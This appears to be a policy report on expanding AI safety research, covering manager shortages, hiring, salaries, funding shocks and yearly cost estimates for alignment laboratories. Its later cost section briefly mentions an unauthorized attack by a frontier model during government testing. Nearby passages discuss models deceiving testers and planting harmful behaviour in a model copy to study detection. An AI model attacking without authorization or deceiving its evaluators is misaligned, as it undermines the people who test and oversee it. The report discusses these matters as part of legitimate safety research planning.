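Funding came fastest where a team already existed. Coefficient funded Resolution in six weeks, whereas ARIA, after months of preparation, allowed nearly five months between inviting full applications and choosing a winner. An open competition is slower, but it can help a funder find people it doesn't know. Coefficient's approach works only while respected teams are ready to start, and each new organization may leave one fewer.

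Research results will take much longer to assess. AISI and FAR.AI have found faults in models that companies could fix. This is good evidence that outsiders can make existing products safer, but little evidence about whether an organization can solve alignment for superintelligence, which none of these groups has had time to do. The next useful evidence about Resolution will come from its hiring. By mid-2027, it should be possible to count how many of its researchers came from other safety groups and how many of those groups replaced them.

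## Hiring evidence: the shortage of experienced research managers

Most people who run AI safety organizations would agree with Penrose that a lack of experienced managers limits growth. In interviews since 2024, they have said that they have plenty of junior applicants and, in some cases, enough money, but too few people who can supervise research. There is much less evidence of a shortage of founders. Slow, cautious hiring probably makes the shortage of managers worse.

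### What employers have wanted since 2024

The most detailed studies come from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports that MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024, for 30 minutes to two hours each. They divided the people employers wanted into "connectors", who start new lines of research, "iterators", who run experiments within an existing one, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. They found that demand for each type depended on the organization's size.

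| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A founder can supervise a handful of people but not 30, which probably explains why groups of 10 to 30 wanted managers most. A typical FRO also has 10 to 30 people.

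In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations said they lacked senior people to supervise newcomers even when they had money to hire them. They therefore looked for researchers who could work alone from the start, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) describes an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The leaders had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

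Job advertisements favour senior people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026. About 32 had explicitly senior titles, and only about four were open to people early in their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, projected that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year. If 1,000 of them took safety jobs, they would need about 143 managers with seven direct reports each.

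METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in August 2026 that METR would like to be many times its current size of 35 staff and could already raise the funds, but could not find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. She was talking about researchers in general, not only managers.

These sources are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of its review depends on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving. MATS also raises donations to train people for the field, so it benefits if donors believe talent is scarce. Its 2025 study summarizes impressions from interviews and has no figures for how many posts were empty or for how long.

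### Research leads, people managers and founders

A research lead has to decide which problems are worth working on and when to give up on one. Employers call this ability "research taste", and MATS suggests it may be the most important skill and the hardest to teach. Some employers said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell who has it and who merely works well under close supervision.

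A people manager needs different skills, such as hiring, settling disputes and noticing when someone is stuck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest senior people to find, but points out that good ones don't have to be great researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers was the "low-hanging fruit" of building the field.

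Part of the problem is that researchers have more status than managers in AI safety. A company's chief executive gets higher pay and more prestige than its engineers, but someone who leads a safety nonprofit may get little extra for much more responsibility. When a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post then appears filled, but the organization may have moved a good researcher into a job they do badly.

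The same review found no solid data on whether founders are scarce, and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising applicants. Its author guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organizations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few become useful. Those figures could mean that there are too few capable founders, or that capable founders cannot find the staff and support they need.

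Funders are short of experienced people too. The review cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they split the $1.8 billion expected in 2026 evenly, each would distribute $30 million to $60 million. Funders also recruit from one another. Coefficient's chief executive told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient to lead its work on disease.

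### Hundreds of applicants for empty posts

Experienced people outside AI safety are applying for these jobs and often not getting them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or help them recruit. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and government. One organization received 670 applications for one post, yet some posts stayed empty for months.

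Reading 670 applications for five minutes each would take 56 hours. One interviewee reported a pace of 30 seconds each. At that pace, the reader would finish in less than six hours but would probably miss good candidates with unfamiliar careers. Some employers also asked applicants about events they had attended or programmes they had joined, which favours those who already know the field.

One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If that team had seven researchers who could not start without a manager, it would lose 4.7 years of research time to the delay. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. A bad manager could waste more than eight months, but waiting is also a serious mistake in a field that expects powerful AI within a few years.

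The interviews can't show how many of the rejected candidates would have done well. Most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article on the subject, so the sample probably overrepresents people frustrated with the hiring process. One employer saw at least 20 apparently qualified people in each round, while another found that candidates with impressive records did surprisingly badly in trial work. A less obvious candidate did better because of their judgement about priorities.

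### Pay and departures

METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in 2026. An older, undated METR advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The top salary may have risen by more than a third, although the figures could be for different jobs. According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was close to that of AI companies but came without stock.

Smaller nonprofits cannot match even the salaries. EleutherAI, which studies how AI models make decisions and maintains datasets for training them, had an annual budget of less than $3 million in early 2025. Its head, Stella Biderman, said that staff members' pay had tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). At The Great Refactor's rates, which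 include benefits and taxes, EleutherAI's budget would pay for about five AI engineers.

Some people will accept lower pay for work they believe in. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also quotes a director at the Allen Institute for AI saying that a mission helps with recruiting but "only goes so far". The researchers who joined OpenAI were also choosing one of the most exciting new laboratories in their field, which most safety nonprofits cannot offer.

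Berger did not tell Smith how many staff government institutes had lost. Better pay might not have kept Irving at AISI, since he moved for family reasons. More people might leave companies to work for evaluators if evaluators had more authority. Painter expected more company employees to join METR if governments set clear rules for testing AI.

### What happens when research budgets rise quickly

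If every safety organization raises its pay to compete for the same managers, donors will spend more without getting much more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Austan Goolsbee, 1998) found this effect in American science. Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train, so part of any sudden increase in federal money raises existing scientists' pay. Wages rose most in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee estimated that analysts who ignored this effect could overstate the benefits of public research spending by 30% to 50%.

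Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow from $550 million to $1.8 billion in one year. If all of it went to salaries, it could support 3.3 times as many people at current pay, but only 1.6 times as many if pay doubled. Goolsbee's result may be too pessimistic for engineers, because AI safety is a small field that can recruit from the much larger software industry. It fits research leads better, because the supply of people with ten years' experience can't grow quickly.

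The US government also doubled NIH's budget, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Universities built laboratories and hired scientists, who then needed their own grants. After 2003 the budget stopped keeping up with inflation, while applications continued to rise.

| | 1998 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for NIH research project grants | About 24,000 | About 46,000 |
| Share that succeeded | 31% | 20% |
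| Awards implied by these figures | About 7,400 | About 9,200 |

NIH was still making more awards than before the doubling, but competition for them was much harder. Young scientists suffered most because they had no established laboratory to fall back on. By then, scientists with PhDs were about 42 on average when they won their first major NIH grant. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid increase in funding and the slowdown after it had caused serious problems for researchers without fixing the poor career prospects of young ones.

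The NIH budget grew by about 15% a year during the doubling, only slightly faster than American spending on the Human Genome Project. The sudden stop was therefore probably more harmful than the speed of growth. AI safety funding is growing much faster and depends on a few companies' share prices. A donor could reduce the danger of a similar stop by setting aside several years of salary for each new researcher before hiring anyone, even if this meant hiring fewer people at first.

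### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most obvious remedy is to hire managers from other fields, and recruiting outsiders helped Barish to rescue LIGO. A reader of *AI safety is maturing*, an article on the shortage of managers and operations staff, objected that AI safety made no visible effort to learn from research teams in established industries. Prejudice is another obstacle. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote in a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety* that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for the field.

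An outsider would find it easier to manage people than to choose a research direction. A laboratory could therefore give each team a research lead who knows AI safety and an experienced manager who handles hiring, deadlines and personnel problems. One manager might serve two or three teams. MATS separates these jobs in its training programme, where mentors advise on research and research managers guide and support the researchers. This is a useful precedent, but a training programme is easier to run than a permanent laboratory because trainees leave after a few months without having to be dismissed.

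Professors have experience of both jobs, but AI companies also want them. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, which could leave society with too few experts to govern what the companies build. A new nonprofit that hired professors would add to this loss. Part-time appointments like Arc's would let them keep teaching, though a professor with two jobs would have less time to manage either group.

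Executive coaching is cheaper than recruiting an experienced research manager and takes nobody away from another institution. Convergent has seen scientists struggle to lead FROs and recommends coaching, but nobody seems to have compared safety leaders who had coaches with similar leaders who did not. Coaching is more likely to help a founder who avoids difficult conversations than one who chooses poor research problems.

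Training schemes have a longer record. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80% of pre-2025 MATS participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organizations in the field. But MATS selects very promising people, many of whom might have done the same without it, and most fellowships train researchers rather than managers. A few newer schemes are for senior people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid fellowship for experienced security professionals and the Anthropic Residency, which gives established technical leaders six weeks to six months of paid research. The residency could bring more leaders into AI research, but they may then stay at Anthropic.

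Employers have suggested four-week work trials to MATS, which could let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a long fellowship. A trial would be especially useful for assessing managers from other industries, whose references may mean little to a safety organization. But someone with a family and a senior job may not be able to leave for a month, so employers would need to pay well or allow part-time trials.

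Sharing operations staff could give existing managers more time. Safety groups can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, and several small groups could share them. If each of 15 managers spent four fewer hours a week on administration, together they would save 60 hours a week, the equivalent of 1.5 full-time managers. A shared office could not easily replace a chief of staff, who must know the organization's people and priorities.

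A donor could also enlarge existing groups, which already have directors, payroll and some experience of working together. Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. That is faster than the 18-month doubling assumed in the growth model, but both teams were small, and their growth doesn't show whether their grants got better or worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the teams probably could not have grown faster without losing quality. Some larger organizations told MATS that they had enough supervisors to take on more people, but that internal limits on staff numbers prevented them.

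New organizations still make sense when a capable team wants to leave its current employer, or when independence matters more than fast growth. Otherwise, the evidence favours adding people to groups whose managers have time to supervise them. A funder could find these groups by asking how many people each manager supervises and how long the last few vacancies took to fill.

### Would AI agents reduce the need for managers?

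These remedies all take time, and AI may soon do much of the work that new researchers would have done. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the work.

If a laboratory could hand 26% of its research to AI without using any extra staff time, it would need 237 researchers instead of 320, and about 40 managers instead of 54. In the earlier growth model, it would reach full size in 5.0 years instead of 5.6. The saving would be much larger if Claude's share continued to rise as it did between February and August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.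 On that timeline, the number of researchers a new laboratory needs would fall sharply before it had finished hiring its first managers.

METR's investigation of Anthropic supports the view that AI already makes a large difference. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests. It also reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

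METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be a strong argument against expecting managers to remain scarce if Anthropic had not removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks from the public version. METR explains that the redactions covered most of the evidence its team found most informative. Anthropic also has thousands of employees and many experienced research leads, so the results may not apply to a nonprofit that has neither.

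Whether AI can replace a research lead depends on its judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested that judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

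Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a less encouraging result when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

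These results are compatible because the tests measured different abilities. In TasteVal, Claude had to find efficient ways to solve problems that the researchers had already chosen. Epoch and METR asked for work that their own experts would consider worth using. A safety laboratory needs both abilities, but its managers spend more of their time on the kind of judgement that Epoch and METR tested.

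Faster experiments could also give those managers more to do. Suppose a manager has seven researchers who each run two experiments a week, and spends half an hour judging each result, or seven hours a week in total. If AI agents let every researcher run 20 experiments a week, that would rise to 70 hours. Using another model to choose the best results would help, but Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so the manager would still have to check some of the rejected results.

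Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled a similar limit on the gains from automating programming. If researchers spend half their time on essential work other than coding, instant coding can at most double their useful output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the limit disappears if AI becomes equally good at the other work. But for now, the time of people who can judge research may be more valuable in a laboratory with many AI agents than in one without them.

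Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and create work for someone else later. They expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Hiring fewer juniors would make it harder to train future managers, because junior researchers have traditionally developed judgement by running experiments and seeing which ones fail. A laboratory that expects to need human research leads in 2030 may have to pay some newcomers to do work that AI could do more cheaply.

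## Cost estimates for an alignment laboratory at frontier scale

The amount of computing power an alignment laboratory needs would depend on which models it used. It could train its own models to match the leading companies' best, or use those companies' models as a customer or an invited tester. It could also work with models about a generation behind, either by training them or by modifying open-weight models, which anyone can download. At 2026 prices, these options range from roughly $70 million to more than $30 billion a year.

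### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $20.9 billion, or $84 billion a year at that rate. That is more than twice the $37 billion that Ransohoff estimated AI donors might give to all causes. The adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) puts at $2.6 billion for the quarter, citing The Wall Street Journal. A nonprofit has no shares to offer its staff instead of cash, so its estimate should include this pay, which raises the total to $94 billion a year.

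Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the same quarter, or $70 billion annualized, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). About $2 billion of the quarter's total went to matching employees' donations, which a new laboratory would not have to do. But OpenAI spent 24% more than in the previous quarter and Anthropic 65% more, so multiplying one quarter's costs by four probably understates what they will spend next year.

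A laboratory without products would need much less, because these companies use a lot of computing to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion (42%) on training models. That share of the two companies' current costs would be $30 billion to $35 billion a year. Training is probably a smaller share now, since Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025. But the laboratory would also have to pay its researchers and run its models for experiments.

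### Could a laboratory reach the frontier for less?

A single training run costs far less than $30 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run with this formula:

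Cost = operations / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H800 has a chip speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose its utilization, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, is 25% and it rents for $2.25 an hour. These are the midpoints of the ranges Denain and Wu use for the main stage of training. A common estimate is that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $51 million, and one ten times larger would cost about $510 million.

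Before the final training run, researchers test ideas, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If the final run costs $500 million, these shares imply total research computing costs of $2.2 billion to $5.2 billion. A thousand staff at The Great Refactor's rates for AI engineers would add $600 million. A laboratory that made one frontier model a year might therefore cost $3 billion to $6 billion, about a tenth to a fifth of the estimate from company accounts.

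The gap is so large partly because the companies develop several models at once and explore ideas that may not work. A newcomer could copy what has already worked, but the evidence that this saves much is weak. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their computing for final training runs, because they would need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its models, which a safety laboratory that depended on the companies' goodwill could hardly do.

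Staying at the frontier would cost more each year. The price of the largest training run rose tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, doubling about once a year. At that rate, a budget of $3 billion to $6 billion would have to reach $12 billion to $24 billion within two years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports even faster growth in total spending on computing, which is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI.

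Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, slightly more than a year of Ransohoff's projected giving. Renting avoids that initial cost, but Anthropic told investors that computing bought under short-term commitments costs significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. A nonprofit that raised its money one year at a time would have trouble signing those longer contracts.

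Hiring would also take too long. At seven people per manager, a thousand researchers need about 168 managers, including those who manage other managers. Under the earlier growth model, a laboratory that started with four managers would take about eight years to train that many.

### Models a generation behind

Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai gives a rough idea of what it costs to train capable models without trying to lead. Over 12-month periods between mid-2024 and September 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Anthropic spent more than ten times their combined total on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the cost of staying this close to the leading companies has tripled since then, as OpenAI's spending on computing does each year, a similar laboratory would now need $420 million to $650 million a year for computing. Employing a hundred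 researchers would bring the total to between $480 million and $710 million.

A laboratory could save most of this cost by starting with an open-weight model. Moonshot AI released one of the largest, Kimi K3, in July 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, running that copy all year would cost $460,000 to $920,000. Long conversations need extra memory, and training the model further needs several times as much.

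Ten thousand chips would let a laboratory run many copies of an open-weight model and retrain some of them. Renting the chips would cost $131 million to $263 million a year, and employing a hundred researchers would bring the annual total to between $190 million and $320 million. The laboratory could examine all of the model's internal calculations, and could train harmful behaviour into a copy to test whether researchers can detect and remove it. But developers of open-weight models usually publish only the finished model, so the laboratory could not see how a particular behaviour developed during training.

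### Buying access to company models

Using company models costs even less. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. Its Opus 5.5 model cost $4 and $20. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. At Fable's prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,100 and $10,500, depending on how many were output.

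If each of a hundred researchers ran a project of this size every week for 50 weeks, the tokens would cost $10 million to $53 million. Salaries would bring the total to between $70 million and $112 million. Some research would need far more tokens, since 210 million shared among 950 agents is only about 220,000 each.

| Laboratory | Main assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, at the companies' pace | 42% of OpenAI's or Anthropic's current costs | $30 billion to $35 billion |
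| Frontier models, copying known methods | One model a year, 1,000 staff | $3 billion to $6 billion, rising fast |
| Own models a generation behind | MiniMax's or Z.ai's costs, tripled; 100 researchers | $480 million to $710 million |
| Open-weight models | 10,000 rented chips, 100 researchers | $190 million to $320 million |
| Company models | Fable 5.1 at list price, 100 researchers | $70 million to $112 million |

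These figures leave out offices, security and most support staff. Even so, the $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give AI safety in 2026 could pay for at least five open-weight laboratories, but not the cheapest frontier laboratory.

### What outsiders can and cannot obtain

Access to company models is cheap partly because it is limited. Customers can study a model's responses but cannot see the calculations that produce them. Evaluators invited by a company can often see more, on terms the company sets.

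| What a researcher might want | Paying customer | Invited evaluator | Laboratory with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | After release | Often before release | After release |
| Test it without its safeguards | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| See its internal activity | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Retrain it | On some models, within limits | Rarely | Yes |
| See its training data and earlier versions | No | Rarely | Only if the developer publishes them |

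OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. It sees a bigger role for them in theory and in ideas that do not fit one company's plans. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund AISI created, which has more than £27 million and typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million. The grant equals about 47 minutes of OpenAI's spending at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI may be right about what outsiders do best, but this division of labour also leaves the research most likely to embarrass a company to the company itself.

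Access is improving in some ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share offering documents that the company will accept evaluators who work inside it. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the company can keep the best evidence from the public, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show.

Outside evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public uses. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it, according to Sacra. If it worked at full scale, evaluators could use it to check that the public is getting the model they tested.

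### Nvidia's computing for British researchers

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing for AI safety research in Britain, at $50 million a year for five years (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026). The recipients include Imperial College London and two research groups, BOLD and SOFAIR. They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against threats in real-world settings (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026).

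At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $50 million pays for 1,900 to 3,800 chips running all year. Together, the recipients could use those chips to train one model of GPT-4's size each year or to run thousands of smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s, which are similar to the chips in this calculation.

Nvidia's pledge of computing is well suited to research on open-weight models, but it is far too small for training at the frontier. It also cannot cover salaries, so the universities will need other money to pay the people who use the chips. When EconoTimes reported the pledge, Nvidia had not settled which British cloud companies would supply the computing or on what terms. If a supplier sets the price of the computing, the donation could look larger than it is. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies whose models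 the researchers may criticize, though many of the researchers have university jobs that do not depend on Nvidia.

### What a frontier laboratory could learn

Supporters of a frontier laboratory argue that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models. The unauthorized attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 supports this argument, because researchers with only older models might have missed such behaviour. But the incident involved AISI testing a company's model, so it shows the value of having access to frontier models more than of training them.

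Training a model gives researchers a clearer advantage in studying how bad behaviour develops. If they save many versions during training, they can find roughly when the model began to deceive its testers. They can then return to an earlier version, change the training data and see whether the deception still appears. A company's customers cannot do this. A laboratory working a generation behind could do it for less than a quarter of the cost of even the cheaper frontier laboratory. It could then ask a company to repeat the most important experiments on the company's latest model.

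The company might refuse, so supporters also want a laboratory that needs nobody's permission. A frontier laboratory could publish bad news about its own models and continue its research even if every company withdrew access to theirs. It would still have to rent chips, though, and the largest suppliers are rarely neutral. Google, for instance, develops its own frontier models, invests in Anthropic and is one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers of computing. A nonprofit that rented from such a company would still depend on the AI industry.

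### Another competitor, and another target for thieves

A safety laboratory at the frontier could also make the race between companies worse, and Anthropic is the obvious example. According to Contrary Research, its founders left OpenAI after disagreements over that company's direction following Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, and Dario Amodei attributed the split to concerns about safety. Anthropic's first round, led by the major AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn, raised $124 million in 2021. The company now spends about 140 times that amount in a quarter. Mowshowitz reads its offering documents as committing it to AI that improves AI, because Anthropic says it would otherwise lose to its rivals, and he concludes that it will not slow down on its own.

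Anthropic would probably reply that having frontier models improves its safety research, and that its rivals would have continued without it. A nonprofit could avoid some commercial pressure by selling nothing and keeping secret any discovery that made models more capable. But its staff could take what they knew to a company, and Denain and Wu point out that just knowing something is possible helps competitors decide where to look.

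Secrecy would also require good security. The weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive, and a thief who copied them would gain much of the benefit of billions of dollars of research. A frontier laboratory would therefore need to defend against foreign intelligence agencies. A laboratory that used only open-weight models would have no secret weights to steal, although it might still have dangerous research results to protect.

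### How earlier nonprofits paid for computing

OpenAI began as a laboratory very much like the one some donors now want. In December 2015, its founders announced $1 billion in pledges for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, although they expected to spend only a small part of it in the next few years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the nonprofit received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. That is less than 14% of the amount pledged, and about $34 million a year.

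In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' profits, with the nonprofit still in charge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that it could not otherwise raise enough for advanced research. The final training run for GPT-3, released the following year, cost only $4.6 million, but if the ratios that Denain and Wu found for later models applied, all the research computing for GPT-3 would have cost $20 million to $48 million, or 60% to 140% of a year's donations. Donations might just have covered this if OpenAI had collected more of the $1 billion it was pledged, but they would not have covered the models that followed.

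The need for revenue has continued to change OpenAI. Altman once called advertising a last resort, but the company began showing adverts in its chatbot in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than 1,200 times what the original donors gave. But any donors who wanted a laboratory that would never have to compete for customers did not get one.

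Anthropic tried to limit this pressure through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission against profit. An independent trust can elect most of its board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares in its public offering, which would raise about $67 billion at the final price of $83. No nonprofit can raise money this way without giving investors a claim on its future profits.

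An endowment would remove the pressure, but at a payout of 5% a year, a laboratory that cost $30 billion a year would need an endowment of $600 billion. All the pools of stock in Ransohoff's estimate, updated for Anthropic's listing, come to about $430 billion. The $3 billion laboratory would need $60 billion, which Anthropic's founders could provide if they kept their pledges. But if the laboratory's costs continued to double each year, they would soon outgrow the endowment.

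Other nonprofits have survived by not competing at the frontier. Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 and later gave it $125 million. It still releases open models, along with their training data and code, but it also builds tools that companies have little reason to make, such as one that detects illegal fishing. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years to develop open models for scientists. That is about $30 million a year, less than a third of the cost of 10,000 chips at the lowest price above. Even so, outsiders can use Ai2's releases to study the whole training process of a smaller model.

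EleutherAI grew out of a group of volunteers who built an open alternative to GPT-3. It no longer tries to build the largest open models, because organizations with much bigger budgets do so. An investor offered to raise $100 million for it, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status. It refused and has stayed independent, even though companies have hired away some of its staff.

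LawZero is closest in purpose to the proposed alignment laboratory. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. He wants to build "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and could help check the behaviour of other AI systems. The $30 million would not pay for one training run of GPT-4's size at the prices above. LawZero can test its ideas on smaller models, but it would need a company or a government to provide much more computing power to show that the ideas work at the frontier.

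### A publicly funded "CERN for AI"

Governments have more money than any donor, so some researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly run particle accelerators too expensive for any one of them. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European version would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. It would develop trustworthy AI and also help Europe compete, so alignment would be only part of its work.

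The plan's average of €10 billion to €12 billion a year is about twice the top of the cost range for the cheaper frontier laboratory, so it looks affordable if Europe could copy known methods. It looks much less affordable compared with company spending, since OpenAI now spends that much in seven or eight weeks. CERN's budget is less than $2 billion a year, and a particle accelerator can remain useful for decades, while an AI model may be out of date within a year.

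In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres that companies and researchers would share, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. The centres could give an alignment laboratory cheap computing, but they would not supply its staff or a research plan.

Government money could bring delays like those of X-Labs and political risks like those that ended the Super Collider. Several governments would also have to agree on who could see the models. Still, a government could provide serious protection against foreign spies, which a donor cannot buy.

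### Falling prices, government partners and donated chips

Cheaper computing would not necessarily make a frontier laboratory affordable. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling steeply but total spending keeps rising because people use so much more. Suppose the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls to a third each year. A model that costs $500 million today would cost $56 million in two years, but if the price of the largest run continued to double each year, a frontier model would by then cost $2 billion. Falling prices therefore help laboratories that work a generation behind much more than those trying to keep up.

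Staff costs would also limit the savings from cheaper hardware. In an earlier study of model development, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost and research staff 29% to 49%. Halving the price of hardware would have cut the total by only about a quarter to a third. A nonprofit laboratory would benefit much more if the companies stopped increasing their spending, perhaps under an agreement to slow down together. With $6 billion a year, it might then reach the frontier and stay there.

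A government partner could help more by changing the rules than by paying for training. If the law required companies to let approved researchers examine their models' internal activity and earlier versions, a laboratory costing about $100 million a year could do much of the work that now seems to need billions. The companies would object that outsiders might leak their secrets, so the researchers would probably have to work on the companies' computers.

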